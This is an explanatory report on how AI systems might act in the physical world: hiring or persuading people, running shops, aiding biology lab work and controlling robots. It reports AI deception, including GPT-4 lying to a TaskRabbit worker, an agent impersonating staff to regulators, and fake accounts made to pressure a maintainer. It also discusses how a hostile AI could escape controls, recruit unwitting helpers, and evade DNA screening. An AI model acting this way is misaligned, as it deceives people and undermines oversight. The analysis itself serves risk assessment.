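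Because of these safeguards, a single faulty program or false message is unlikely to cause a lasting crisis. An attack that disabled several banks at once would strain the safeguards much more, because each one depends on officials having accurate records and enough time to act.

### When a financial loss hurts people

A fall in share prices causes material harm mainly through debt, since it does not itself destroy goods such as houses or food. For example, a bank might have assets of £100 billion and owe £96 billion to depositors and other lenders. If its assets lose 5 per cent of their value, it has £95 billion and can no longer repay everybody. Lenders who suspect this refuse to lend to it, so it stops lending to companies, and some of those companies cannot pay wages.

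In 2008, financial losses led to recession across the world. American households lost about $11 trillion of wealth, according to the official inquiry. US output fell by about 4 per cent, unemployment rose from 5 to 10 per cent, and employers cut 8.7 million jobs. The 2010 flash crash briefly erased nearly a twelfth as much wealth, but it caused no recession because prices recovered before lenders had to act on them. In 2008, the mortgages behind the losses really were bad. To cause a recession, an AI that only frightened investors would have to keep them frightened for weeks or expose existing weaknesses.

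The effect on deaths is less obvious. Reeves, McKee and Stuckler (2014) linked the recession to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America, but Finkelstein and colleagues found that it lowered the overall American death rate by about 2.3 per cent, partly because reduced economic activity made the air cleaner. Poor countries had less protection, and Friedman and Schady projected in 2009 that the crisis would lead to 30,000 to 50,000 additional infant deaths in sub-Saharan Africa that year. An economic loss on this scale can therefore kill people far from where it began, although the worst financial crisis in living memory did not stop essential services in rich countries.

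If a payments failure stopped people from buying food or receiving wages for several weeks, the harm might approach a catastrophe even if no farm or lorry were damaged. Ireland's economy kept going when a strike closed the main banks for about six months in 1970. People went on paying each other with cheques that nobody could cash, and shopkeepers and publicans judged whose cheques were good because they knew their customers. A supermarket that takes mostly card payments from strangers would find it much harder to judge who could pay, and a government would probably have to guarantee purchases or ration food until the banks had rebuilt their records.

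## Whether AI can get people to act for it

The thieves who robbed Bangladesh's central bank in 2016 needed people to turn the stolen balance into cash in person. People can do almost any physical job that a machine can't, such as fitting a pump or collecting a parcel from an unfamiliar address. If AI can reliably get people to do such jobs, whether by paying, persuading or deceiving them or by managing them as an employer does, its lack of a body matters much less.

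Who chose the goal also matters. When a user asks an agent to hire a courier, the agent saves the user some effort, and the user remains responsible for the errand. If an agent hired a courier for a purpose nobody had given it, its user might not know there was anything to stop. Nearly all the evidence concerns AI systems following instructions, though some used methods nobody had requested.

### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

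The best-known case took place before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The model hired a worker to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out, and lied about being a robot. ARC Evals' log of the test, *The TaskRabbit example*, shows how much the testers helped.

The testers, whose group is now called METR, told GPT-4 to hire a human to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. They gave it a false name, a debit card with $250 on it and an account on TaskRabbit, a site where people offer to do odd jobs. The model had no browser, so a researcher clicked and typed for it. GPT-4 offered $20, and a worker opened the account about 15 minutes after the chat began.

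The login page then showed another CAPTCHA. GPT-4 proposed delegating it to a copy of itself, but a researcher replaced this reasoning with a hint that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. The worker solved one, then jokingly asked whether the client was a robot. GPT-4 reasoned that it should not reveal that it was a robot, and claimed to have a vision impairment. The worker solved a second CAPTCHA, but it expired before GPT-4 could enter the answer, and the testers stopped there.

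The test is therefore weak evidence of whether GPT-4 could have thought of hiring somebody or carried out the plan alone. The lie is better evidence of what the model would do without being told to, because the testers had supplied a false name but had not told it to deny being a robot.

### Hiring people for errands

In 2026, an AI agent can hire people online without a researcher operating the website for it. RentAHuman, a website that opened that February, lets agents post jobs and pay people directly through an API. It reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 jobs publicly visible on 20 February and found that software had posted at least 99 of them. One job was to deliver an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time, and another offered $10 for photographs of a glacier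 with location data. The median pay across all the jobs was $25.

Mehta and Deshkumar could not rule out that people were behind the software. It is also unclear how much work anybody did. Clients had marked 37 jobs as completed, but 35 of those had no record of a hired worker. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter earned nothing.

The site still had few AI clients in late May, when *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) audited 779 jobs from it and a smaller rival. Almost half the jobs involved physical action, but clients had already cancelled 404 of the 779, and only 72 had a label naming an agent or bot as the client. The label is unreliable, since in February the site had described nearly every client as human, including those that posted through software. Two rival sites had only four open jobs between them in August.

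These figures suggest that many people are willing to work for AI agents, but few agents have both the money and a reason to hire them. Rentahuman describes uses such as recording household chores to train robots and helping an AI manage a laundromat, which are projects that people set up. But little hiring on such a marketplace is weak evidence that AI can't hire people, because an agent with a bank card could use the same hiring websites that people use.

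Some of the jobs were plainly dishonest. Eight involved opening online accounts in bulk or for payment in cryptocurrency, and four involved posing as another person at work or in job interviews. Mehta and Deshkumar found that seven simple screening rules would have flagged 52 of the 303 jobs, one of them wrongly, but the site was not using such rules.

### Shops with an AI in charge

Running a shop is harder than arranging an errand, because the work goes on for months and the mistakes add up. In 2025, Anthropic and the startup Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the first version sold metal cubes at a substantial loss and claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Newer models and better tools then largely eliminated the loss-making weeks.

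The improved shopkeeper still came close to breaking the law on two occasions. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions in advance, which American law has banned since 1958, and it offered an employee $10 an hour to act as a security guard, well below California's minimum wage. Colleagues pointed out both mistakes. People also approved its purchases and stocked its shelves. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that *Wall Street Journal* reporters testing the system manipulated it into giving away its entire stock.

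Andon Labs went on to open a real shop in San Francisco. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), it gave a Claude-based agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card and told it to run the business at a profit. Luna chose the stock and the interior design, hired contractors, advertised jobs and interviewed applicants. Andon Labs' founders signed the lease and helped with permits, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). When Luna interviewed the two people it hired, it did not tell them at the start that their boss would be an AI. It also scheduled nobody to work on opening day, but persuaded one of them to come in at the last minute.

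Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that the shop was down $62,000 after four months. Many new shops lose money at first, so the loss alone doesn't show that Luna was incompetent. Luna also approved every leave request, including some that left nobody to open the shop, which is stronger evidence of incompetence.

A café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm in April 2026 had similar trouble. Willison (2026), quoting the company, says its AI manager, Mona, ordered 6,000 napkins, and 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. Mona spent about $38,000 and took in $9,000 while running on a Google model, according to ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע*. Andon Labs then switched Mona to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which cut back the orders. Willison objects that the suppliers and officials who had to deal with Mona's mistakes never agreed to take part in an experiment.

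These trials show that an AI with a budget can get people to fit out a room, stock it and serve customers. They also show how much the AI relies on a company. Andon Labs legally employs Luna's staff and guarantees their pay, so an applicant takes little risk by accepting a job from a machine. In Andon Labs' latest trial, a vending business in the New York office of the AI company Reflection, the agent has to find its own stock and arrange deliveries. Andon Labs still limits the agent's spending and has a person approve its bank transfers (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). An AI working against its owner would have to escape such controls and also fake the legal backing that a company provides.

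### Changing opinions

Persuading people to act would cost an AI less than paying them. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) published the largest experiment on AI persuasion in *Science*. Nearly 77,000 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The most persuasive set-up moved them by about 16 points on average compared with a control group, and by about 26 points if they had disagreed at the start. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to a model remained. The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and about 30 per cent of the claims from the most persuasive set-up were inaccurate.

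Before the 2024 US election, Lin and colleagues (2025) had about 2,300 Americans talk to a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The model arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opinions of candidates shifted more, by about 10 points. In a study of 2,724 people, Costello and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o could strengthen belief in a conspiracy theory about as much as it could weaken it.

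Such results are weak evidence that AI could persuade people to make sacrifices or commit crimes. Someone who moves from 40 to 50 on a question about rail fares gives up nothing. Even people who sincerely intend to act often don't. Webb and Sheeran (2006) combined 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions, by 0.66 standard deviations on average, and found that behaviour changed by only 0.36. Much of that behaviour, such as exercise, was ordinary and carried no legal risk.

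The average effect can also understate the risk, because a plotter doesn't need to persuade the average person. Suppose willingness to commit some crime follows a bell curve, and only people more than 4 standard deviations above the average would do it, or about 32 in a million. If a chatbot raised everybody's willingness by 0.3 standard deviations, that number would rise to about 108. Almost everyone would still refuse, but the plotter would have 76 more possible helpers per million people. No large experiment has tested whether a chatbot can shift willingness to commit a serious crime, so this example shows only that a small average effect doesn't prove safety. A plotter who approached a million people would also create a very large number of witnesses.

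### Two men and their chatbots

People have sometimes taken drastic action after long conversations with a chatbot. On Christmas Day 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told police he had come to kill the Queen. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a companion on the app Replika. When he told it he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed, and prosecutors said it had encouraged his plan. Officers arrested him before he hurt anyone, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years.

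The chatbot probably reinforced Chail's plan, but the case doesn't show that it caused the attack. The judge found that Chail had become psychotic, and the court heard that he had applied for military and police jobs hoping to get close to the royal family.

In a more recent case, an AI allegedly gave a person much more direction. Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man, killed himself in October 2025. His father sued Google in March 2026, alleging that its chatbot Gemini had convinced Gavalas that it was his sentient wife and had sent him on missions in the real world. According to the lawsuit, on one mission he went to a site near Miami's airport with knives and tactical gear to intercept a lorry carrying a humanoid robot, but no lorry came. Google said that Gemini had told him it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis line many times.

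Neither man had asked his chatbot to recruit anyone, and there is no good evidence that either chatbot had a plan of its own. A model that continues whatever story its user believes could produce the same messages. Such messages endanger the user and people nearby, and with more than a billion people using AI, even very rare cases will recur. But a person in a delusion is unreliable, so an AI whose plan depended on timing would do better to hire a courier.

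### Deceiving people who would otherwise refuse

Deception works without changing anyone's values, because the victim believes the act is harmless or required. The Arup employee who sent $25 million to thieves was trying to do the job properly. Telephone hoaxes have led people to do much worse. In about 70 incidents in the United States up to 2004, a caller posing as a police officer got managers of restaurants and shops to detain and strip-search employees. The caller needed only a voice and a claim to authority, and AI can now produce both.

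AI agents have also deceived people without being told to. Mona impersonated two of the café's employees in emails to city regulators, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real software project. In both cases, people set the goal and the model chose a dishonest way to reach it. This behaviour falls between following instructions and pursuing a goal of the model's own, and it is the kind with the most evidence.

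### Software as a manager

Millions of people already take instructions from software at work. Uber's software selects which driver to offer a trip and sets the passenger's fare. In many warehouses, a handheld scanner shows workers which shelf to go to next. The Verge reported in 2019 that one Amazon warehouse in Baltimore had dismissed about 300 workers in roughly a year for low productivity. Amazon's system tracked each worker's pace and automatically generated warnings and dismissals, although supervisors could override them.

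These systems work within rules a company has set. Luna had more discretion but used it badly. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written. According to The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, Luna gave the employee repeated warnings and extra training for months, and recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs asked it to search its memory for the policy. People at the company then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

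Two Anthropic researchers, Trenton Bricken and Sholto Douglas, have discussed a much closer form of control. Bricken described a future in which AI can do everything except physical tasks, so people wear earphones and camera glasses while an AI watches and tells them what to do. Windows Central's *Anthropic researchers say next-generation AI models will reduce humans to "meat robots"* quotes this as the "really scary future", along with Douglas's caveat that AIs would not necessarily want it. The equipment is already on sale, and an expert who could see what a novice sees could help with a repair. Such guidance would make unskilled helpers more useful, though some skills also take practice.

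People obey such systems because an employer pays them, and they can quit. The forecast is therefore more relevant to how AI could do physical work with its owner's approval than to how it could escape control. But if a hostile AI gained access to a company's scheduling software, staff might follow its instructions for some time, since a driver can't see who chose the next address, provided the instructions looked like ordinary work.

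### What helpers would notice

Identity checks are one obstacle. Swedish businesses need an electronic identity called BankID for many official steps, and Mona could not get one. It did get a permit for outdoor seating through a police website that didn't ask for BankID, although the police sent back its first application, which included a sketch of a street it had never seen. On RentAHuman, identity checks mostly apply to workers rather than clients. YeckehZaare found that 31 per cent of jobs asked for proof of the worker's identity, while workers had no reliable way to tell whether a client was human.

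Police can arrest the people who act for a distant recruiter, even when they can't arrest the recruiter. In March 2024 arsonists burned a warehouse in east London that held goods bound for Ukraine. Dylan Earl had organised the attack after contacting Wagner, a Russian mercenary group, over the messaging app Telegram. Police caught Earl and the men he recruited, and in 2025 a judge sentenced Earl to 17 years, but police couldn't reach the people he had messaged in Russia. An AI could be just as hard to arrest, so the threat of punishment would have to deter the people who help it.

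A larger plot would also require more people to keep quiet. If each helper has a chance q of alerting somebody, and they decide independently, the chance that none of *n* helpers does so is (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at 1 per cent:

- 10 helpers stay silent 90 per cent of the time
- 100 helpers stay silent 37 per cent of the time
- 500 helpers stay silent less than 1 per cent of the time

An AI might need only a few people to carry out a single act of sabotage, but it would probably need far more to seize power from governments. A later section covers how many people an AI would need to keep itself running.

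People who fear AI reply that hired workers need not know what they are working on. Someone who photographs a gate or delivers a box has nothing to report, which brings q close to zero. Mehta and Deshkumar make the same point about RentAHuman, where workers see a description of the task but not its purpose. Likewise, few of an ordinary company's suppliers know what their parts are for.

A murder in 2017 suggests that people can even be tricked into killing someone. At Kuala Lumpur airport, two women smeared a nerve agent on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, and he died soon afterwards. Both said they had believed they were playing a prank for a television show. Malaysian prosecutors later dropped the murder charge against one and accepted a guilty plea to a lesser offence from the other.

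Splitting a plot into separate tasks also makes it harder for websites to screen. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends filters that recognise a harmful combination of harmless-looking tasks. A client could defeat such a filter by placing each order with a different company, unless the companies compared their records. Comparing records would intrude on the privacy of every honest customer.

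But people can unknowingly help with a plot only while their own tasks look innocent. Most dangerous jobs include at least one step that looks suspicious, and whoever does it must be willing, deceived or very incurious. The women in Kuala Lumpur did not have to know the purpose of their task, but the North Korean agents who recruited them and supplied the poison did. An AI might be able to do the recruiting, but somebody would still have to make the nerve agent, and a chemist hired for that would have far more reason to ask questions than an actor hired for a prank.

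## How far AI helps with laboratory work in biology

A plotter who can't trust a hired scientist to keep quiet could try to do the laboratory work alone, with an AI model as a tutor. Researchers can test whether this would work by giving two groups of beginners the same laboratory, letting only one group use AI, and counting how many people in each succeed. This measures uplift, which is how much better people do a task with AI than with the other resources they have, usually the internet.

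The stakes are higher than for most crimes, because an infectious disease can spread far from where somebody released it. A single successful attack could be a catastrophe. A later section covers whether a pandemic could cause extinction.

### Skills that are hard to write down

The history of weapons programmes supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, that a biological attack takes tacit knowledge as well as information. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies such programmes at George Mason University, argues in her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that they depended less on recipes than on experienced people who could work together. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people, but its secrecy kept them from learning from one another. One Soviet plant had detailed written instructions from older sites but still needed years,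 and visits from those sites' staff, to make the same product.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and members with science degrees. None of its biological attacks in the early 1990s seems to have killed anybody, though its chemical attacks did. These attacks happened decades ago, however, and biologists can now buy much of what earlier scientists had to make themselves.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object that the term "tacit knowledge" groups together skills of very different difficulty. They work at SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risks. They estimate that a beginner can learn to handle small volumes of liquid or keep a sample sterile in days with a supervisor, or in weeks without one, but that learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to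 diagnose a failure that no manual describes takes years. They add that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022. This figure shows that many people can learn the skills, but those students had teachers, so it doesn't show that people can learn them alone.

Some sceptics rely on the number of steps instead. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, points out that someone with a 50 per cent chance at each of seven steps would complete all seven less than 1 per cent of the time. But this assumes a single attempt at each step. With three independent attempts, the chance of passing a step rises to 87.5 per cent:

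0.875⁷ ≈ 39 per cent

How much an AI tutor helps a beginner depends largely on whether it can find the beginner's mistake, because extra attempts don't help someone who keeps repeating the same mistake.

### Written tests

The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and its partners published in 2025, uses written questions to assess knowledge of practical virology. According to SecureBio, it has 322 questions, many of them about why an experiment went wrong. The test leaves out openly hazardous material. Expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions chosen to suit their expertise, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 per cent on the test. According to METR (2026), o3 outperformed 94 per cent of the experts in their own specialities.

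Scores have kept rising. In April 2026 a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52 per cent, higher than any expert SecureBio had tested. By May the latest models were scoring 55 to 61 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

A high score is good evidence that a model has some of the knowledge of experienced virologists. It is weaker evidence that the model can help a beginner. Each question comes from an expert who has already noticed the problem and described the relevant details in technical language, whereas a beginner may not realise that anything is wrong.

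*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) tested beginners on eight sets of written tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Beginners who used models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. But the models often did better still without a human. On the virology test, beginners with models scored only 28 per cent, well below what o3 scored alone, so they were failing to use much of what the models could provide.

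### Uplift studies by AI companies

AI companies have run trials in which people write a complete plan, which is harder than answering questions. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares the published studies. In one from 2025, Anthropic measured an uplift of 2.53 times with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times with the smaller Sonnet 4. The company also ran a laboratory study and found no evidence of uplift, but the study had only eight participants, too few for a firm conclusion.

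In a trial that Anthropic published in April 2026, biologists with PhDs but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. People using the AI model Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, compared with 6.6 for people using an earlier model, Opus 4.6. The best procedure contained two errors. Mythos Preview did about as well without a human, averaging 4.0.

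The groups had only 6 to 12 people each. A plan with two fatal errors fails just as one with six does, so working plans could appear suddenly as the number of errors falls, as successes did in the simulated attack on an industrial control system. Anthropic adds that even a perfect plan would be hard for experts to carry out.

To test a later model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked teams of biologists and AI specialists to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of general microbiologists from those of plant-disease specialists, and the best team of generalists outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. This suggests that AI can replace a good deal of specialist knowledge in planning. In separate tests, however, some of the model's figures were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and others were guesses. Users who knew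 enough to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others built them into their plans.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a post by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the results of a similar exercise with Anthropic's newest model in November. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No plan to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

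Anthropic cannot say with confidence whether its recent models would significantly help people with basic technical training to make known weapons. It treats the models as if they would and restricts them accordingly. In June 2026, Anthropic also judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

### A trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from a real laboratory. Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked alone for eight weeks in summer 2025, in up to 39 four-hour sessions.

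The five tasks were measuring liquids accurately, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a type of virus used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no instructions. Participants could try each task as often as they liked, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was whether people completed the middle three tasks, which together model the core of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). Parry, Williams and colleagues had surveyed experts and people with strong forecasting records, who expected higher rates of 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

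So few people finished that the comparison is very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

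People with AI tended to do better on other measures. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those without, and those with AI finished about six days earlier. People with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages that the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers combined data from all the tasks and estimated that AI would raise success at a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

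For the three core tasks together, the same model's estimate of the factor was 1.32, and the top of its range was 2.35. Multiplying the internet group's 6.6 per cent success rate by these figures gives roughly 9 and 16 per cent. Either increase would matter if many people were trying to cause harm, but most beginners would still fail, even if someone else had paid for and stocked the laboratory.

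The results give mixed support to the idea that tacit knowledge is a barrier to laboratory work. More than half the people without AI grew cells, which experts had expected to require a teacher, but very few assembled the DNA or produced the virus. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show what a technique or a healthy sample looks like. Over the weeks, those who had AI came to think less of it, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped.

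### Wrong advice

Much of the failure had causes other than poor manual skill. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models for the DNA task. In this task, people had to choose the right pieces from a supplied collection and the right way to join them before doing any practical work.

The original analysis counted 56 of the 77 people with AI as having requested the right pieces. But many of them had also requested other pieces, and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 people made a final attempt that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded, so the practical success rate may have been as high as 41 per cent. If all 60 people who requested materials had received correct advice and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished the task, roughly twice as many as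 did.

That estimate covers only one task, and it is probably too high, because people who spotted bad advice were likely also better at the practical work. Still, it weakens the claim that only a lack of hands-on skill held people back. The reanalysis found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

### Newer models and more skilled people

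Participants mainly used models from the o3, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 generation, and GPT-5 became available partway through. These models are now more than a year behind the best. They also had their safety filters turned off. The public Claude Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A member of the public may therefore get less help from today's best model than the participants got from weaker ones. But downloadable models are only months behind the best, and their users can remove the safeguards.

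No completed laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to be public. The Active Site study cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, a co-author explains in the METR post, and AI companies kept releasing new models during that time. The post recommends running a trial every six months.

There is even less evidence about trained biologists, because no controlled trial has measured how much AI helps them at the bench. They can ask AI better questions than beginners can and recognise more of its wrong answers. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that organised groups can pool skills and equipment to use information that a lone beginner couldn't, and that insiders can bypass many checks. In OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 suggested changes that made a standard laboratory procedure 79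 times as efficient. Trained scientists did the experiments and reported the results back to the model, so the study shows what AI can add to their skill but didn't test whether AI can replace it.

### Laboratories that carry out instructions

Automation could make a beginner's lack of skill matter less. Laboratory robots measure and mix liquids by following a program, and some companies run laboratories that accept experiments over the internet. Their customers need to specify the experiment but don't have to carry it out by hand.

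Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described their AutoDNA system in *Nature* in 2026. Turner (2026) explains in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that AutoDNA's AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into an experiment, then operate the instruments. In one demonstration, the system stored a digital message in DNA and read it back.

People had built and configured the laboratory. They also prepared the chemicals, restocked supplies, dealt with several equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. All the experiments used DNA or similar molecules, with no living cells or animals. AutoDNA is therefore far from Noah Smith's scenario of a terrorist taking over robotic virus laboratories. But the people helping AutoDNA did not have to include the person making the request, so a customer could benefit from skills they lacked.

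Such a laboratory creates a new risk but also a new opportunity to stop an attack. Nobody oversees a person working in a garage, but a laboratory that accepts outside requests can verify its customers, keep records and refuse. AutoDNA first tests its instructions in a simulation, which catches mistakes such as taking a measurement before loading the sample. But the computer scientist James Zou pointed out in a commentary on the work that running an experiment safely is different from checking whether anyone should run it. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's creators, accepts that it would need a dedicated security plan, including steps that require human approval.

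### Screening DNA orders

The best-established check of this kind is screening by companies that make DNA to order. A careful supplier compares each order with known dangerous sequences and verifies the customer's identity. If something looks wrong, a specialist reviews the order before the company makes the DNA.

Screening of gene synthesis orders is incomplete. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, promise to screen both orders and customers, and by an often-quoted estimate they have about 80 per cent of the world's capacity. Other suppliers may screen less carefully or not at all. Few countries had made screening compulsory by the end of 2025. The United States announced rules in 2024 that tied federal research money to buying from suppliers that screen, but a presidential order in May 2025 called for the rules to be revised.

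Screening can also miss dangerous orders. With the FBI's approval, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised pieces of a dangerous virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. In 2025 Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that some screening software failed to recognise them. This work was done only on a computer. After an update, the software caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. General-purpose models have been less successful. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview's designs could get past screening or assemble correctly, but could not reliably do both.

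Even perfect screening of DNA orders would not stop an insider who already has a dangerous sample. People could also bypass suppliers by using machines that make DNA in their own laboratories, unless manufacturers build checks into the machines. Governments are starting to spend more on such problems. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million promised by OpenAI and Anthropic.

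### How long the gap may last

The gap between written and laboratory results shows that a model can give a correct answer that a beginner is unable to use. The gap has several causes, which could weaken at different speeds, so it does not show that the need for practical skill will always protect us.

Bad advice from AI is probably the obstacle shrinking fastest, and the reanalysis suggests that newer models have already corrected some of it. Beginners may also get better at using AI. In the trial, 40 per cent of those with AI never uploaded a picture for it to examine. A model receiving video from camera glasses would not depend on them to notice a problem first. The simpler skills will still take weeks or months of practice, and the hardest will take years. Automated laboratories could remove some of that delay, but only for people with access to one, and their operators can refuse work.

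A reasonable guess is that much of the gap in planning could close within a year or two, while the gap in practical work lasts longer, perhaps into the 2030s for tasks that robots cannot yet do. The timing is uncertain partly because companies release new models faster than researchers can organise careful trials, so beginners with AI could become considerably more capable before anyone publishes a measurement of it.

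## How far AI controls robots, vehicles and weapons

Most laboratory robots repeat a programmed sequence at a bench that people have set up for them. To replace a hired helper, a robot would have to work in rooms and with objects it had never encountered. Handling objects is harder for robots than moving around. Driverless taxis, which only have to get from one place to another, already carry paying passengers, and an armed drone needs less dexterity than a robot that loads a dishwasher.

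### How a language model learns to move a robot

A vision-language-action model (VLA) starts as an AI model trained on text and images from the internet. Developers then train it on recordings of robots at work, so that it can output movements as well as words. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces the method to Google's RT-2, which wrote each movement as a short piece of text. Because of its earlier training, a VLA doesn't have to learn what a teapot is from robot data, as the roboticist Benjie Holson explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*.

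Many of the recordings come from teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through a task, often hundreds of times. Each moment of a recording pairs the camera images, the instruction and the positions of the robot's joints with the movement the person chose. Training adjusts the model until its output is close to that movement. The startup Physical Intelligence trained its model π0 on about 10,000 hours of robot data. Such data are expensive to collect, so developers also use video of people doing things with their hands. Nvidia used 20,000 hours of it for GR00T N1.7. But video contains no motor commands, so developers still need some robot data to connect a hand's movements with a robot's.

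A robot also needs commands faster than a large model can produce them. Suppose its motors take 50 commands a second and the model runs only twice a second. The model then has to output commands in batches:

50 ÷ 2 = 25 commands per batch

While the robot carries out one batch of movements, the model uses new images to compute the next. By the end of a batch, the robot is acting on images at least half a second old. That delay is short enough for folding a towel but too long for catching a falling glass.

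Many developers pair a slow planner with a fast controller. The planner is a large model that interprets an instruction such as "clear the table" and chooses the next step. The controller is a smaller program that many times a second turns this step and the latest sensor readings into motor commands.

Language models have controlled robots poorly in tests without such a controller. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) estimates that keeping a legged robot balanced takes about 83 commands a second. The tested models managed 0.2 to 0.4, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. Even when the researchers paused the simulation while each model worked, no model could get a humanoid to stand up. With a robotic arm, which does not need to balance, the best model completed 5.5 per cent of tasks.

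The language models did much better when they gave instructions to a trained controller. When a vision-language-action model (VLA) moved the arm, adding a language model as supervisor still lowered the overall success rate a little, because it sometimes overrode good movements. But the strongest language models helped with tasks that the VLA couldn't do alone.

### Success on unfamiliar tasks

Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some vision-language-action models with near-perfect test scores fail after small changes to the scene. The most informative results therefore come from tests with tasks, places or robots that were not in the training data.

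Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a model that can recombine skills it learned separately, for example to use an unfamiliar kitchen appliance. The model had learned to fold laundry with other robots. It then folded T-shirts with an industrial robot for which the company had collected no folding data, and succeeded 80 per cent of the time, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization*. Experienced human operators did about as well on their first attempts with that robot.

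The model's success can depend heavily on how a request is worded. BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup* reports that the model used an air fryer correctly in 5 per cent of attempts, then in 95 per cent after a researcher spent half an hour improving the instructions. It couldn't yet make toast from a single command, but it could if somebody talked it through the steps.

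Another method is to predict the result of each possible movement before making one. *World Action Planner* (2026) describes a system that learned to do this in a new setting from ten failed attempts and no successful ones. It then completed two new tasks on a real robot in 70 and 60 per cent of trials, while a conventionally trained model never completed either.

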